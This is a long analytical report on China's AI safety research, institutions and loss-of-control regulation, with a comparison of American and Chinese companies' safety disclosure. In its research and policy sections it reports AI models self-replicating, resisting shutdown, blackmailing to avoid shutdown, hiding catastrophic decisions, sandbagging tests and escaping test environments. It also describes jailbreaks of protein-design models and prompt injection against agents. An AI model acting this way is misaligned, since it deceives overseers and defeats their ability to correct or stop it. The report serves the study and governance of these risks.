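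But the laboratory's own models compete with the ones it might test. Graylin and colleagues also found little public evidence that the laboratory could demand to see an unreleased model from Alibaba or DeepSeek. Its director, Zhou Bowen, oversees both the building and the testing of models, and he also helps write the standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that he chairs the AI safety working group at TC260, the national standards committee.

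BAAI has trained models such as Emu3.5 and has worked with Singapore on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The American government has put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. This makes it harder for BAAI and American researchers to work together.

At the universities, safety research depends on a few professors and their students. To qualify for Concordia AI's 2024 list of 11 key groups, a group needed one senior researcher who had guided three papers on frontier safety in the past year, a low bar for a large laboratory. Tsinghua had more than one group on the list. Fudan's group had studied watermarks for AI-generated text and the safety of models that use outside tools. The list also included Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company.

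Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, roughly a city-level version of a national AI safety institute. The institute's ForesightSafety Bench is a set of tests covering autonomous agents, robots and risks to human survival.

Concordia AI is also based in Beijing. It wrote a risk management framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, and one of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Foreigners who don't read Chinese rely heavily on its newsletter to learn what Chinese safety researchers are doing. Concordia AI has a stake in how that research is seen. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, wrote an article headed "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S." The newsletter's editors choose papers they find interesting,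 so it can show that a kind of work exists but not how common it is.

Some of the same people also speak for China abroad. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an international report on AI safety research, lists a 14-member steering committee (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Five members work at Chinese institutions: Zhou, Tse, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Foreign scientists who meet them will hear real concern about advanced AI, but may overestimate how widely other Chinese researchers share it.

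Alignment work in Shanghai and Beijing overlaps a little more than Graylin and colleagues suggest. They describe Shanghai as building the tools for testing models and Beijing as identifying which risks to test for. But the Shanghai laboratory also helped write a framework for managing risk, and Zeng's institute in Beijing has published technical work on which parts of a model make it safe.

### A network launched in Paris

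At BAAI's conference in June 2024, several Chinese experts said publicly, in reply to the American physicist Max Tegmark, that they would like a national safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then tried to become that institute, and that websites appeared that claimed to represent it. In September, at the United Nations, Zeng showed a slide that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

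The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists its founding members as Tsinghua, Peking University, the Institute of Automation, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute (which Yao leads), and two government-affiliated think tanks, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The last of these had done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to represent the interests of industrial development, or simply to handle administration, as it does for several industry associations.

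CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in talks with foreign institutes, and it also advises the government. Xue introduced it in Paris as China's counterpart to those institutes. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues wrote that CnAISDA seemed to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget, and that its listed address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. ChinaTalk described it similarly in 2026, as a network of people who already work for other institutions. By comparison, Britain's institute began with a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, who test models and do their own research.

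The Chinese government's role in CnAISDA is also unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, wrote that it was "established with government support", but Singer and colleagues could not determine which department provided that support. The name varies with the audience. The English version puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese version puts it after and uses a word meaning "network" where the English has "association".

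The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris also differs between the two languages. The English version says that scientists and governments should "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls for early warning about such systems but mentions no thresholds, so it doesn't commit anyone to deciding in advance how much danger is too much. The English version opposes "the manipulation of public opinion and disinformation", while the Chinese mentions only making and spreading false information. These differences may be accidents of translation, but a foreign official who read only the English would think the members had agreed to more than the Chinese says.

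Both versions say the international community should have the means to stop dangerous models from spreading. This is hard to reconcile with releasing open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. Fu defended open models in an article about the launch. She accepted they may be easier to misuse, but argued that more people can find their faults.

Using a network let the government avoid choosing between rival institutions and brought together people who already knew how to test models. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes partly from existing bodies. Graylin and colleagues think foreigners who asked where China's safety institute was may have been asking the wrong question, since several organisations together now do much of an institute's work. CAICT, for example, invited companies to register their models for safety tests in June and July 2026,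 and would then issue certificates and publish results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). Participation is presumably voluntary, so companies that expect poor results can decline.

China's testers have no legal power to demand access to models, but the American centre has also depended on voluntary cooperation. The larger difference is that nobody works only for the CnAISDA network. If two of its members disagreed about whether a model was dangerous, it isn't clear who would decide or who would have time to repeat the tests.

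CnAISDA has at least made AI safety more prominent at public events. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

### Correcting answers and erasing knowledge

Peking University's best-known alignment researcher is Yang Yaodong. In one of his projects, which he and his colleagues call weak-to-strong correction, a small model learns to revise a larger model's answers. Developers train the small model on pairs of original and improved answers, and don't have to retrain the large one. The method assumes that improving an answer is easier than writing one. But the small model can correct only the faults it can detect, which will be a problem if the larger model is much more capable and its mistakes are subtle.

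Researchers at Peking and Tsinghua have also worked on unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a trained model. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes their method. Earlier techniques trained a model to do badly on unwanted material, which tends to suppress the knowledge but leave traces that further training can revive. The researchers instead used a mathematical operation called a projection to change the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent what it is processing.

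In the simplest kind of projection, *h* is a hidden state and *u* is a direction of length 1 that carries the unwanted knowledge. The projection removes the part of *h* that lies along *u*:

h′ = h − (u · h)u

Suppose *h* is (3, 4) and *u* is (1, 0). The result is (0, 4). It would also be (0, 4) if *h* were (7, 4), so nobody can tell from the result whether the first number was 3 or 7. A method that only made the first number smaller would have left some information to recover.

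The team tested the method by making models forget school science subjects from one set of questions and hazardous knowledge from another, and it outperformed the alternatives they tried. They also claim that retraining cannot bring the knowledge back, but the arithmetic shows only that nobody can recover the old number from the projected one. A model might still relearn the same facts from new data and store them in another direction. The method may be worth using anyway if relearning takes a lot of effort.

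A team at South China University of Technology took a different approach to the same danger, which is that people retrain open-weight models to remove their safeguards. The team trained a model to answer harmful questions with harmless but irrelevant text, so that a request for bomb-making instructions might produce instructions for making coffee. If an attacker then retrains the model to give harmful answers, it loses its general ability to follow instructions and is of little use for anything. The team found that this defence did better than others on several benchmarks. It can't stop an attacker from choosing a model that lacks it.

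These methods are especially relevant to China, where many leading developers release their models' weights and so have to build any protection into the model beforehand.

### Will an agent copy itself, or lie?

Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether AI agents would copy themselves without being told to. Self-replication is a common concern in work on loss of control because an agent that had spread to many machines would be hard to switch off. The researchers wrote two scenarios in which an agent might have a reason to copy itself. In one, a system comes under sudden heavy load and a copy could help monitor it. In the other, someone reduces the resources the agent runs on.

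They divided self-replication into four stages, in which the agent recognises that its situation calls for action, forms an intention to replicate, makes a copy, and checks that the copy has achieved its purpose. Over half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency towards what the researchers call "uncontrolled self-replication".

Dividing the process in this way is useful because a model has to get through every stage. With a 90% success rate at each of the four stages, it would complete them all about 66% of the time. A model that often forms the intention but fails to make the copy is safe only until its technical skills improve, while one that never forms the intention may stay safe for longer. The headline result is harder to interpret because, in the first scenario, an agent might make a copy only to do its job well. That could still be dangerous, but it's different from an agent acting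 to preserve itself, and an instruction to ask permission first might be enough to prevent it.

A study with authors from Tsinghua and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute examined how models make decisions in wars, pandemics and similar emergencies. The team ran 14,400 simulations on 12 leading models. Many of the models took catastrophic actions without being told to, then tried to cover them up. Models with stronger reasoning often posed a higher risk and were more likely to deceive.

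No government is about to let a chatbot control its missiles, and a model in a war game may partly be continuing a kind of story that is common in its training data. The attempts at concealment are more informative, because a model that hides a bad decision in a simulation might also hide one in ordinary office work. The finding about reasoning suggests that models won't automatically become safer as they become more capable.

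Other Chinese tests cover the misuse of AI. Researchers from Peking University, two other Chinese universities, Stanford and Princeton collected 429 toxins and viral proteins and tried to get protein-design models to reproduce them. With the right prompts, up to 70% of attempts succeeded despite the models' safety filters. A computer-generated sequence is still a long way from a weapon, because someone has to make the protein and get it to work, but the result shows that the filters are weak. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank found a similar weakness in coding models, most of which lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

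Concordia AI has also begun to track such risks over time. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen several times over. It had launched a new version of its monitoring platform weeks earlier, so some of the rise may come from changes in the tests rather than in the models.

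### Supervising a system that knows more than you do

Chinese researchers also work on scalable oversight, a problem that OpenAI made famous when it set up its superalignment team in 2023. Today's training methods depend on people telling good answers from bad ones, and this will fail if a system's work becomes too difficult for people to judge. Researchers are looking for ways to keep people's judgements useful in that case.

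A team from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Xiaohongshu proposes that people should judge criticisms instead of answers. Suppose an AI writes a long mathematical proof that nobody has time to check. A second system objects that step 12 divides by zero. A third replies that an earlier step rules out zero at that point. A person then has to check only that earlier step. In the team's experiments, people often found a critique of a critique easier to judge than the original answer, and judged it more accurately.

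An AI has to write the critiques, but the team found that current models struggle to criticise their own work repeatedly in this way. The critics may also be dishonest. If they all share the same hidden fault, the chain may never reach the step that matters, and the person at the end will approve a bad answer with more confidence than before.

Researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy used debate for a similar purpose. They had two strong models argue about a question, which helped a weaker model learn to judge the answers. The weaker model could then give better feedback when it supervised the training of a stronger one. The weak model stands in for a human, and the strong model for a future system that knows more than people do. This setup is convenient, but a weak model does not make the same mistakes as a person, and today's strong models may be less likely to mislead their supervisor than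 a future system would be.

Zeng Yi doubts that supervision of this kind will be enough. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed "super co-alignment", in which people and AI would adapt to each other and jointly shape their shared values. People would still make the final decisions, with help from automated checks. But the AI would need something like self-awareness and empathy to work out what people want and put their wellbeing first without constant instruction.

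One argument for this is that human values change, and often should. If people in 1800 had built a superintelligence and permanently fixed their values in it, their acceptance of slavery would have become permanent too. An AI that could discuss values with us might avoid that. But mutual adaptation also makes failure harder to recognise. If an AI persuaded everyone to care less about their freedom, people and the AI would end up agreeing, but few of us would call that a success. It's also unclear how anyone could verify an AI's empathy, since a system that only predicts what an empathetic person would say could pass the same tests. Leaving the final decision to people is therefore the safest part of the proposal, and also the most conventional.

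### Interpretability is no longer so rare

In 2024, Concordia AI found that Chinese researchers had done relatively little work explaining what happens inside frontier models, partly because its count left out smaller models, which much Chinese interpretability research used. That finding now looks out of date. Two 2025 issues of Concordia AI's newsletter list at least seven papers on the subject, and its *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports more in 2026.

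Researchers at Xi'an Jiaotong University studied models that process both images and text. They found that some attention heads, the components that select which parts of the input to use, respond to unsafe prompts before the model starts to answer. Using these heads to detect attacks cut the share that succeeded from 80% to under 5%, and the model remained useful for normal requests. Another team, from Hong Kong, Harbin and Microsoft, found that a model's refusals depend mainly on one direction in its internal activity, with smaller directions linked to features such as tone and role-play. An attacker can also use this knowledge to look for prompts that avoid the directions that produce a refusal.

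Many of these papers use interpretability to stop harmful requests. Someone worried about loss of control would also want to know whether a model is hiding its aims, which is probably a harder problem because researchers don't have a list of known bad prompts to compare. One paper, with authors in Hangzhou and at an American university, comes closer to this by studying how a model's internal representation of the truth changes when it is told to deceive.

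### What China studies more, and what it studies less

Chinese and American researchers work on most of the same main topics, including unlearning, scalable oversight and attacks on models. Chinese safety researchers seem to give more attention to robots. The Shanghai AI Laboratory researches the safety of AI in physical machines, and Zeng's tests also cover it. China's robotics industry is a practical reason for this work. More than 200 robotics companies exhibited at the 2026 conference in Shanghai.

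Loss of control is also becoming a more common subject, at least among specialists. Sina Tech's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026) reports that on 19 July 2026, experts at a forum during the conference discussed agents that escape control and how to respond in an emergency. But Graylin and colleagues found that this risk was still largely absent from the priorities of Chinese AI developers.

Two kinds of American work have few obvious Chinese equivalents. One is AI control, Redwood Research's approach to models that may be deceptive. The closest match in Concordia AI's lists is a 2025 paper from Nankai University and a state research academy on "provable safety under extreme threat models". The other is the search for a theoretical fallback method, which Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center pursues. There may be Chinese papers on both that Concordia AI did not select. But such work may well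 be rare, because small nonprofits developed much of it in America before companies or officials took an interest, and China has hardly any such nonprofits.

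## How does the Chinese state treat loss of control?

Chinese officials openly describe loss of control as a danger, as Xi Jinping did in July 2026. But the texts that describe it in most detail are guidance, which companies can ignore without breaking the law. The binding rules mostly cover data, content and services for the public. A mandatory standard for AI agents may narrow this gap, but its drafters had only begun work in mid-September 2026.

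| Date | Text | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Interim Measures on generative AI | Binding | Training data, content and security checks for public services |
| September 2024 | TC260 framework 1.0 | Guidance | Future AI that competes with people for control |
| September 2025 | TC260 framework 2.0 | Guidance | Adds "preventing loss of control" as a principle |
| November 2025 | CAICT report | Research | Loss of control as a medium-to-low priority |
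| April 2026 | Rules on AI companions | Binding | Emotional chatbots, with extra protection for children |
| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents | Government policy | "Operational loss of control" |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | Speech | Keeping AI under human control |
| September 2026 | TC260 framework 3.0 | Guidance | Deception, refusal to shut down, escape from tests |
| In drafting | Standard for AI agents | Binding once issued | Not yet settled |

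### A danger for later

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was the first of three yearly editions. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that would obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. In the 2025 edition, TC260 added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence. According to an expert commentary on the internet regulator's website, the new principle of "preventing loss of control" was about threats to human survival.

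CAICT, the research institute under the industry ministry, saw less urgency. According to Concordia AI, CAICT named two "frontier risks" of models in a November 2025 report. One was "alignment resistance", presumably models resisting attempts to align them. The other was self-awareness, for which CAICT cited a case of AI agents conversing in a non-human language. That is poor evidence of self-awareness, because programs can switch to a more efficient code without being aware of anything.

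CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave data leaks from chatbots medium priority because they do less harm but happen often and involve technology already in use. It gave loss of control over general AI medium to low priority because, although it considered the risk very severe, it thought it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. It still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

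A ranking by expected harm could look very different. Suppose a data leak has a 90% chance of happening and does one unit of harm, while loss of control has a one in 10,000 chance and does a million units. The expected harm is 0.9 units from the leak and 100 from loss of control. But CAICT was ranking what regulators should work on, which depends partly on how mature the technology is. Regulators can write useful rules for existing chatbots, but rules for a system nobody has built may not address its actual risks. So loss of control's low rank may partly reflect how little regulators can do about it yet.

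Two months later CAICT published a second report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告 (2026)*, with more experimental evidence. It cited tests in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 runs, although testers had told it to allow shutdown, and a scenario in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, facing shutdown, tried to blackmail people in 84% of runs. CAICT suggested disguising tests as ordinary tasks and monitoring models' written reasoning to catch those that behave well only when they notice a test. It admitted that existing methods for identifying and testing AI risks are seriously inadequate.

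In February 2026 CAICT also widened its safety benchmark, which had narrowed to hallucination and coding models the year before. The new version includes deception, self-awareness and loss of control, but Concordia AI found that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new version's topics. The first results were for agents that run on users' own devices. Many of these agents still failed to reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

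### Agents that do not stop

Loss of control became a more practical concern in early 2026, when an agent called OpenClaw spread quickly in China and officials repeatedly warned about it. The national cybersecurity emergency team warned that instructions hidden in web pages could trick OpenClaw into leaking data. The Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", whose title drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu.

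In May, China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued a joint policy on AI agents. According to CNA, it lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers must get better at detecting improper behaviour by agents, intervening to block it, and recovering from it. Users should know which decisions an agent makes on its own, and the final decision should remain theirs.

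"Operational" loss of control seems to be a milder problem than the one Bengio and colleagues describe, in which people could regain control only by accepting extreme losses, or not at all. A duty to recover makes sense only if recovery is possible. If an agent keeps deleting a company's files after its user tells it to stop, the company can still disconnect the server and restore a backup. Tools for detecting and interrupting an agent that ignores instructions would also be useful against a more dangerous one, though.

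The duty to improve the ability to intervene is vague, since a developer could meet it and still have bad safeguards. CNA calls the policy's demands "rules", but mentions no minimum level of performance and no penalty.

### What Xi said in July

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai contained his first known mention of loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) as a risk specific to AI. His earlier warning, in January, was about future technologies in general. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes him as saying that AI should "always remain under human control".

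Xi's speech matters partly because top leaders had seemed uninterested. In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the internet regulator organises, published a report on threats to human survival. The report proposed international emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments. But official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI, and Concordia AI concluded that experts, not political leaders, were behind this discussion. Xi's speech makes that conclusion harder to defend.

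Arcesati finds no clear sign that Chinese leaders worry about alignment as foreign safety researchers understand it. She thinks Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks may suggest that he worries about flaws in the design of models. This is weak evidence, because TC260 uses the same words for its own categories. In its latest framework, inherent risks include models that deceive testers, but also biased training data and foreign export controls on chips.

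Arcesati also mentions an essay published in the Party's leading theory journal the day before the speech. The essay seems to treat people's own judgement and power as part of human control. In this sense, officials who approve whatever a chatbot recommends have lost control, even if the chatbot obeys every instruction.

In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group attributes the timing to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged behind, she writes, decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating their applications was enough. Chinese models have since approached the frontier, and a country that wants to lead on AI has to discuss the dangers other countries worry about. Lu leaves open whether action will follow. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter limits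 on what companies may release. But Xi also reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI.

### What Framework 3.0 lists

On 14 September 2026 TC260 released the third edition of its framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee worked under the guidance of the internet regulator, with help from research institutes and companies. In the preface, the committee writes that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the technology will outrun people's ability to foresee and control it.

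The framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those arising from its use and the resulting risks to society. The first group includes models that break rules to complete a task, for example by taking system privileges or outside resources without permission, bypassing safeguards, deceiving evaluators, hiding their real abilities or refusing a user's instructions. TC260 also lists insufficient alignment during training, which leaves a model without a real understanding of safety rules. It criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safeguards, and open models because users can remove them.

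A separate box describes cases from industry reports. A few models disabled a shutdown script and went on working. Others noticed they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done. Some escaped from a test environment and broke into real systems to raise their scores. TC260 doesn't name a company, but the last case closely matches what OpenAI's agents did in July. In 2024 the committee had described loss of control as a future possibility, but this time it cited incidents.

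The second group has new headings for agents and for robots. TC260 includes among the cybersecurity risks an agent that forms its own intention to attack a network while pursuing a legitimate task. This resembles what alignment researchers fear, because nobody has told the agent to do harm.

### What it asks of developers

TC260 wants people and institutions to grade each risk by where the AI is used, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, and then match the safeguards to the grade. Its framework has separate guidance for AI developers, deployers, operators and users, and an appendix on managing agents. According to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), companies should build safety into every step from a product's design to its withdrawal. Poe Zhao, an analyst who founded the publication Hello China Tech, told The Indian Express that the framework also asks developers to check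 safety during training.

Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write the framework, told CNR that checks have three layers: companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and make spot checks. This is a sensible defence against a dishonest company, but it works less well against a model that hides its abilities, since the model could hide them at all three layers if the tests are similar. Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of the internet regulator, told CNR that China still lacks regular professional testing of safety guardrails, contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components.

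None of this is compulsory. In *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！ (2026)*, an interview for state television, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng compared the framework to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company. He thinks companies will want to comply because regulators can judge them by it, and because complying will earn users' trust. The first incentive could be strong for a company that needs the same regulator's approval for its next product. But a company can't tell in advance which parts of the framework the regulator will check.

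Zhao explains that binding duties come mainly from the 2023 rules on generative AI. These rules cover the handling and labelling of training data and allow regulators to inspect that data and the algorithms. If agents at a Chinese company broke out of a private test, as OpenAI's did, the rules might not apply because the company might not yet have a public service. Zhao adds that publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as providing a service either.

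Rules on ethics review from April 2026 are a partial exception. Concordia AI reports that universities, research institutes and companies must have an ethics committee review AI projects before they start, with a second review by experts for certain high-risk projects. Reviewers could use this process to ask about loss of control early on, but how much they will do so depends on standards that have not yet been issued.

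### The working group and the agent standard

TC260 set up WG9, a working group for AI safety, on 20 March 2026. Until then, a group that also covered quantum computing and other new technologies had handled the subject. WG9's four vice-chairs, who serve under Zhou Bowen, come from CAICT, the cybersecurity emergency team, a police ministry research institute and a centre that evaluates information technology security. Three of the four come from bodies that deal with conventional security, which may influence what the group regards as an AI risk.

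At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to recognise one another's test results. TC260's six priorities for 2026, as listed by Concordia AI, are more ordinary: grading the security of applications, measuring the maturity of organisations' AI security, companion chatbots, agents, guardrails, and data protection. Concordia AI has since joined WG9, so it now reports on a group it belongs to.

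The standards also lag behind the frameworks. In January 2025 TC260 published a plan for the standards it would write to implement its 2024 framework. By spring 2026 it had not updated the plan for the framework's 2025 edition, and a third edition came out a few months later.

Binding requirements seem closest for AI agents. In spring 2026 TC260 published a study that identified 11 threats and proposed eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. Most of the threats were immediate, such as data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. But TC260 also proposed limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

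By mid-September, according to CNA, China had started drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. Separately, TC260 issued a practice guide in July on deploying and using agents securely, and on 18 September it asked for public comments on another about developing them. Zhao points out that both are only guides.

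### Does Beijing mean it?

One view is that Beijing now takes loss of control seriously. This would explain why TC260 went from discussing a hypothetical scenario to discussing real incidents within two years, why Xi raised the subject in public, and why regulators want a mandatory standard for agents even though they already have guides. The Foreign Ministry also urged countries to strengthen safeguards against AI "getting out of control", even as it criticised American calls to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

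Some of the alarm, however, may come from fear of attack by foreign models. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Someone with that fear might warn about dangerous AI without worrying that Chinese developers will lose control of their own models. Fear of attack calls for stronger network defences, while fear of losing control calls for testing Chinese models before release. Press reports suggest that China may restrict exports of its models, but this would not show which fear motivates Beijing, because it might simply want to stop technology from leaking abroad.

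How Chinese regulators respond when a Chinese model misbehaves is a better test of the government's concern. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. If regulators take no interest in cases like this, or if CAICT never runs its new tests for deception and loss of control, it will be hard to believe that the Chinese government is very worried.

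The other view is that the state's language on loss of control goes further than any duty regulators can enforce. Regulators published draft rules on AI companions in December 2025, finished them in April and put them into force in July. They can evidently write binding rules within months when they want to, yet loss of control has been covered by three editions of non-binding guidance since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written about the second edition, explains that the internet regulator has avoided new binding law and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. Framework 3.0 also calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority" and encourages regulators to leave room for mistakes in new products.

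This view could underestimate informal pressure. In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules. If regulators delayed a model because it had deceived its testers, the framework would have had a real effect even though it is voluntary. A law would be stronger evidence. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed letting the State Council, China's cabinet, suspend the development or deployment of AI that poses an extreme risk. But in April 2026 two articles in state media argued against a unified AI law, one on the grounds that conditions were not ripe. In August a Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into AI legislation, though such research is still well short of a bill.

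Both views can be right, since officials may sincerely worry about a danger before they know how to regulate it. The evidence that officials are really concerned is strongest for agents that disobey people or break into other systems, and much weaker for a permanent takeover by AI. The sceptics are right so far about legal duties. The agent standard could change that, unless its drafters leave out deception and self-replication, as TC260 did when it turned its 2024 guidance into a national standard.

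## Do American and Chinese companies act on safety differently?

Yes, they differ mostly in what they tell the public. The leading American developers publish much more about how they test their strongest models, and they give outsiders more chances to test those models before release. But xAI, an American company, scores below two Chinese companies on a widely used safety index. The four American companies that had promised to pause if their models became too dangerous have weakened or dropped that promise. The worst known incidents of 2026 also involved AI agents from American companies. How much Chinese companies test in private is largely unknown.

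### A count of 857 releases

SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, 31 of the models (3.6%) had a published safety result tied to that model, and nine (1.1%) had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The other 13 presumably had statements too vague to count or too hard to match to one model.

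According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for a number or a substantive finding on matters such as harmful output, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It did not count a company's general claim that it had trained a model safely. SemiAnalysis treated each size and variant as a separate release, and did not apply a result for the main model to the others. The total includes 116 research models and 741 meant for products.

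A company can have a low percentage even if it does decent testing on the models that matter most. If a company releases one model in ten sizes and thoroughly tests only the largest, it scores 10%, while a company that releases a single model with a flimsy test scores 100%. SemiAnalysis itself warned against ranking companies by these percentages. The count also goes back to 2021, when publishing such results was not yet normal anywhere.

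Concordia AI reportedly found that five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with at least one release in the past year. This figure is unconfirmed, but it is compatible with SemiAnalysis's because it counts companies instead of releases. If ten companies each released 80 models in a year, and five of them published a result for one model each, half of the companies would have published something, but only 5 of the 800 releases (0.6%) would come with a result. Concordia AI's figure also covers a shorter period, which would raise it further if Chinese practice has improved. It is more useful for judging whether companies publish safety results at all, while SemiAnalysis's is more useful for judging what a developer is likely to know about a particular model before downloading it.

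SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, which also release many small variants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards or similar reports for some of their major launches, so the American percentage would probably be higher, but the size of the gap can't be determined from this count. SemiAnalysis also reported a narrower finding that matters more for frontier safety: no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering all three of cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control.

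### Tests that outsiders never see

A company that publishes no safety results may still have tested its model. Baptista, in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, notes that the count measures public disclosure, not what companies do internally. Chinese regulation requires some testing, because a company must file with the internet regulator before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* explains that the company must first satisfy officials that the model won't say the wrong things.

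However, this test mainly concerns content. A model could easily pass it and still help someone break into a network, or be able to deceive its testers. Although the filing requirement is good evidence that Chinese companies test their models, it is weak evidence that they test for the dangers that worry alignment researchers.

CAICT also tests models but, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, does not publicly attribute scores to particular companies. In late 2024 it tried various attacks on seven language models and nine models that handle both images and text. It released the results, but a hospital choosing between two of those models could not use the results to compare them.

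Several companies describe their precautions in general terms. DeepSeek says it conducts safety assessments and red-teaming throughout development, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. DeepSeek also advises people who use agents to restrict their permissions and require human approval for significant operations. Tencent has a safety framework covering data, algorithms and operations. These descriptions may be accurate, but they don't show how many people each company has testing for safety.

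Published results let outsiders repeat a test and notice what the company left out, but they don't guarantee that the company will act on a bad result. OpenAI tested its flattering version of GPT‑4o and launched it despite a warning from expert testers. American companies also write their own system cards and can choose tests on which they expect to do well.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* is the broadest comparison. Seven outside reviewers, including Stuart Russell and Zeng Yi, graded nine companies on evidence the institute collected up to 3 June 2026. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, four of which appear here. An overall score of 4.0 is an A.

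| Company | Home country | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US (owner) | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | D |
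| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies 0.74, a gap of about one point. The gap between Anthropic and xAI is twice as large. On current harms, which includes safety benchmarks, privacy and military use, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored higher than both Meta and xAI. The Chinese companies did worst on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and examination by outsiders.

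None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to the rules they operate under in China. The American companies have frameworks, but some lack numerical limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. At xAI, no procedure connects a breached limit to a decision about release, which makes the limit close to useless. No company scored above a D+ in a separate category for plans to prevent existential catastrophe.

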